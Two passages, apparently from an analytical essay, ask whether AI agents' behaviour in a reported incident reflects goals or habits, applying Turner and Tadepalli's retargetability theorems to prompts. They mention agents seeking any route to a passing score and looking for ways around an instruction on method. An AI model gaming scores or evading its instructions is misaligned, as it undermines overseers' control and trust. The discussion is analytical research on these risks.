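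The two readings overlap. A habit of looking for any route to a passing score, applied flexibly for several days, is hard to distinguish from a goal. A goal that an agent picks up from a message can also guide complicated plans for as long as the message stays in its context. On the evidence so far, the agents pursued ends within a run, but those ends depended heavily on the task, the instructions and the other agents. It is therefore misleading to speak of the model as having a single goal, since the same network can pursue different things in different settings.

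This applies the theorems to prompts, which their original examples mostly leave out. Turner and Tadepalli's definition of a retargetable procedure allows any kind of input, so the input could be a set of instructions instead of a training reward. If changing the instructions can switch a model from staying within its limits to breaking them, the model may be retargetable in their sense. But the count would then be over possible prompts, and people don't choose either prompts or rewards at random. One prompt in the incident also did tell the agents which method to use, and they looked for ways around that instruction.
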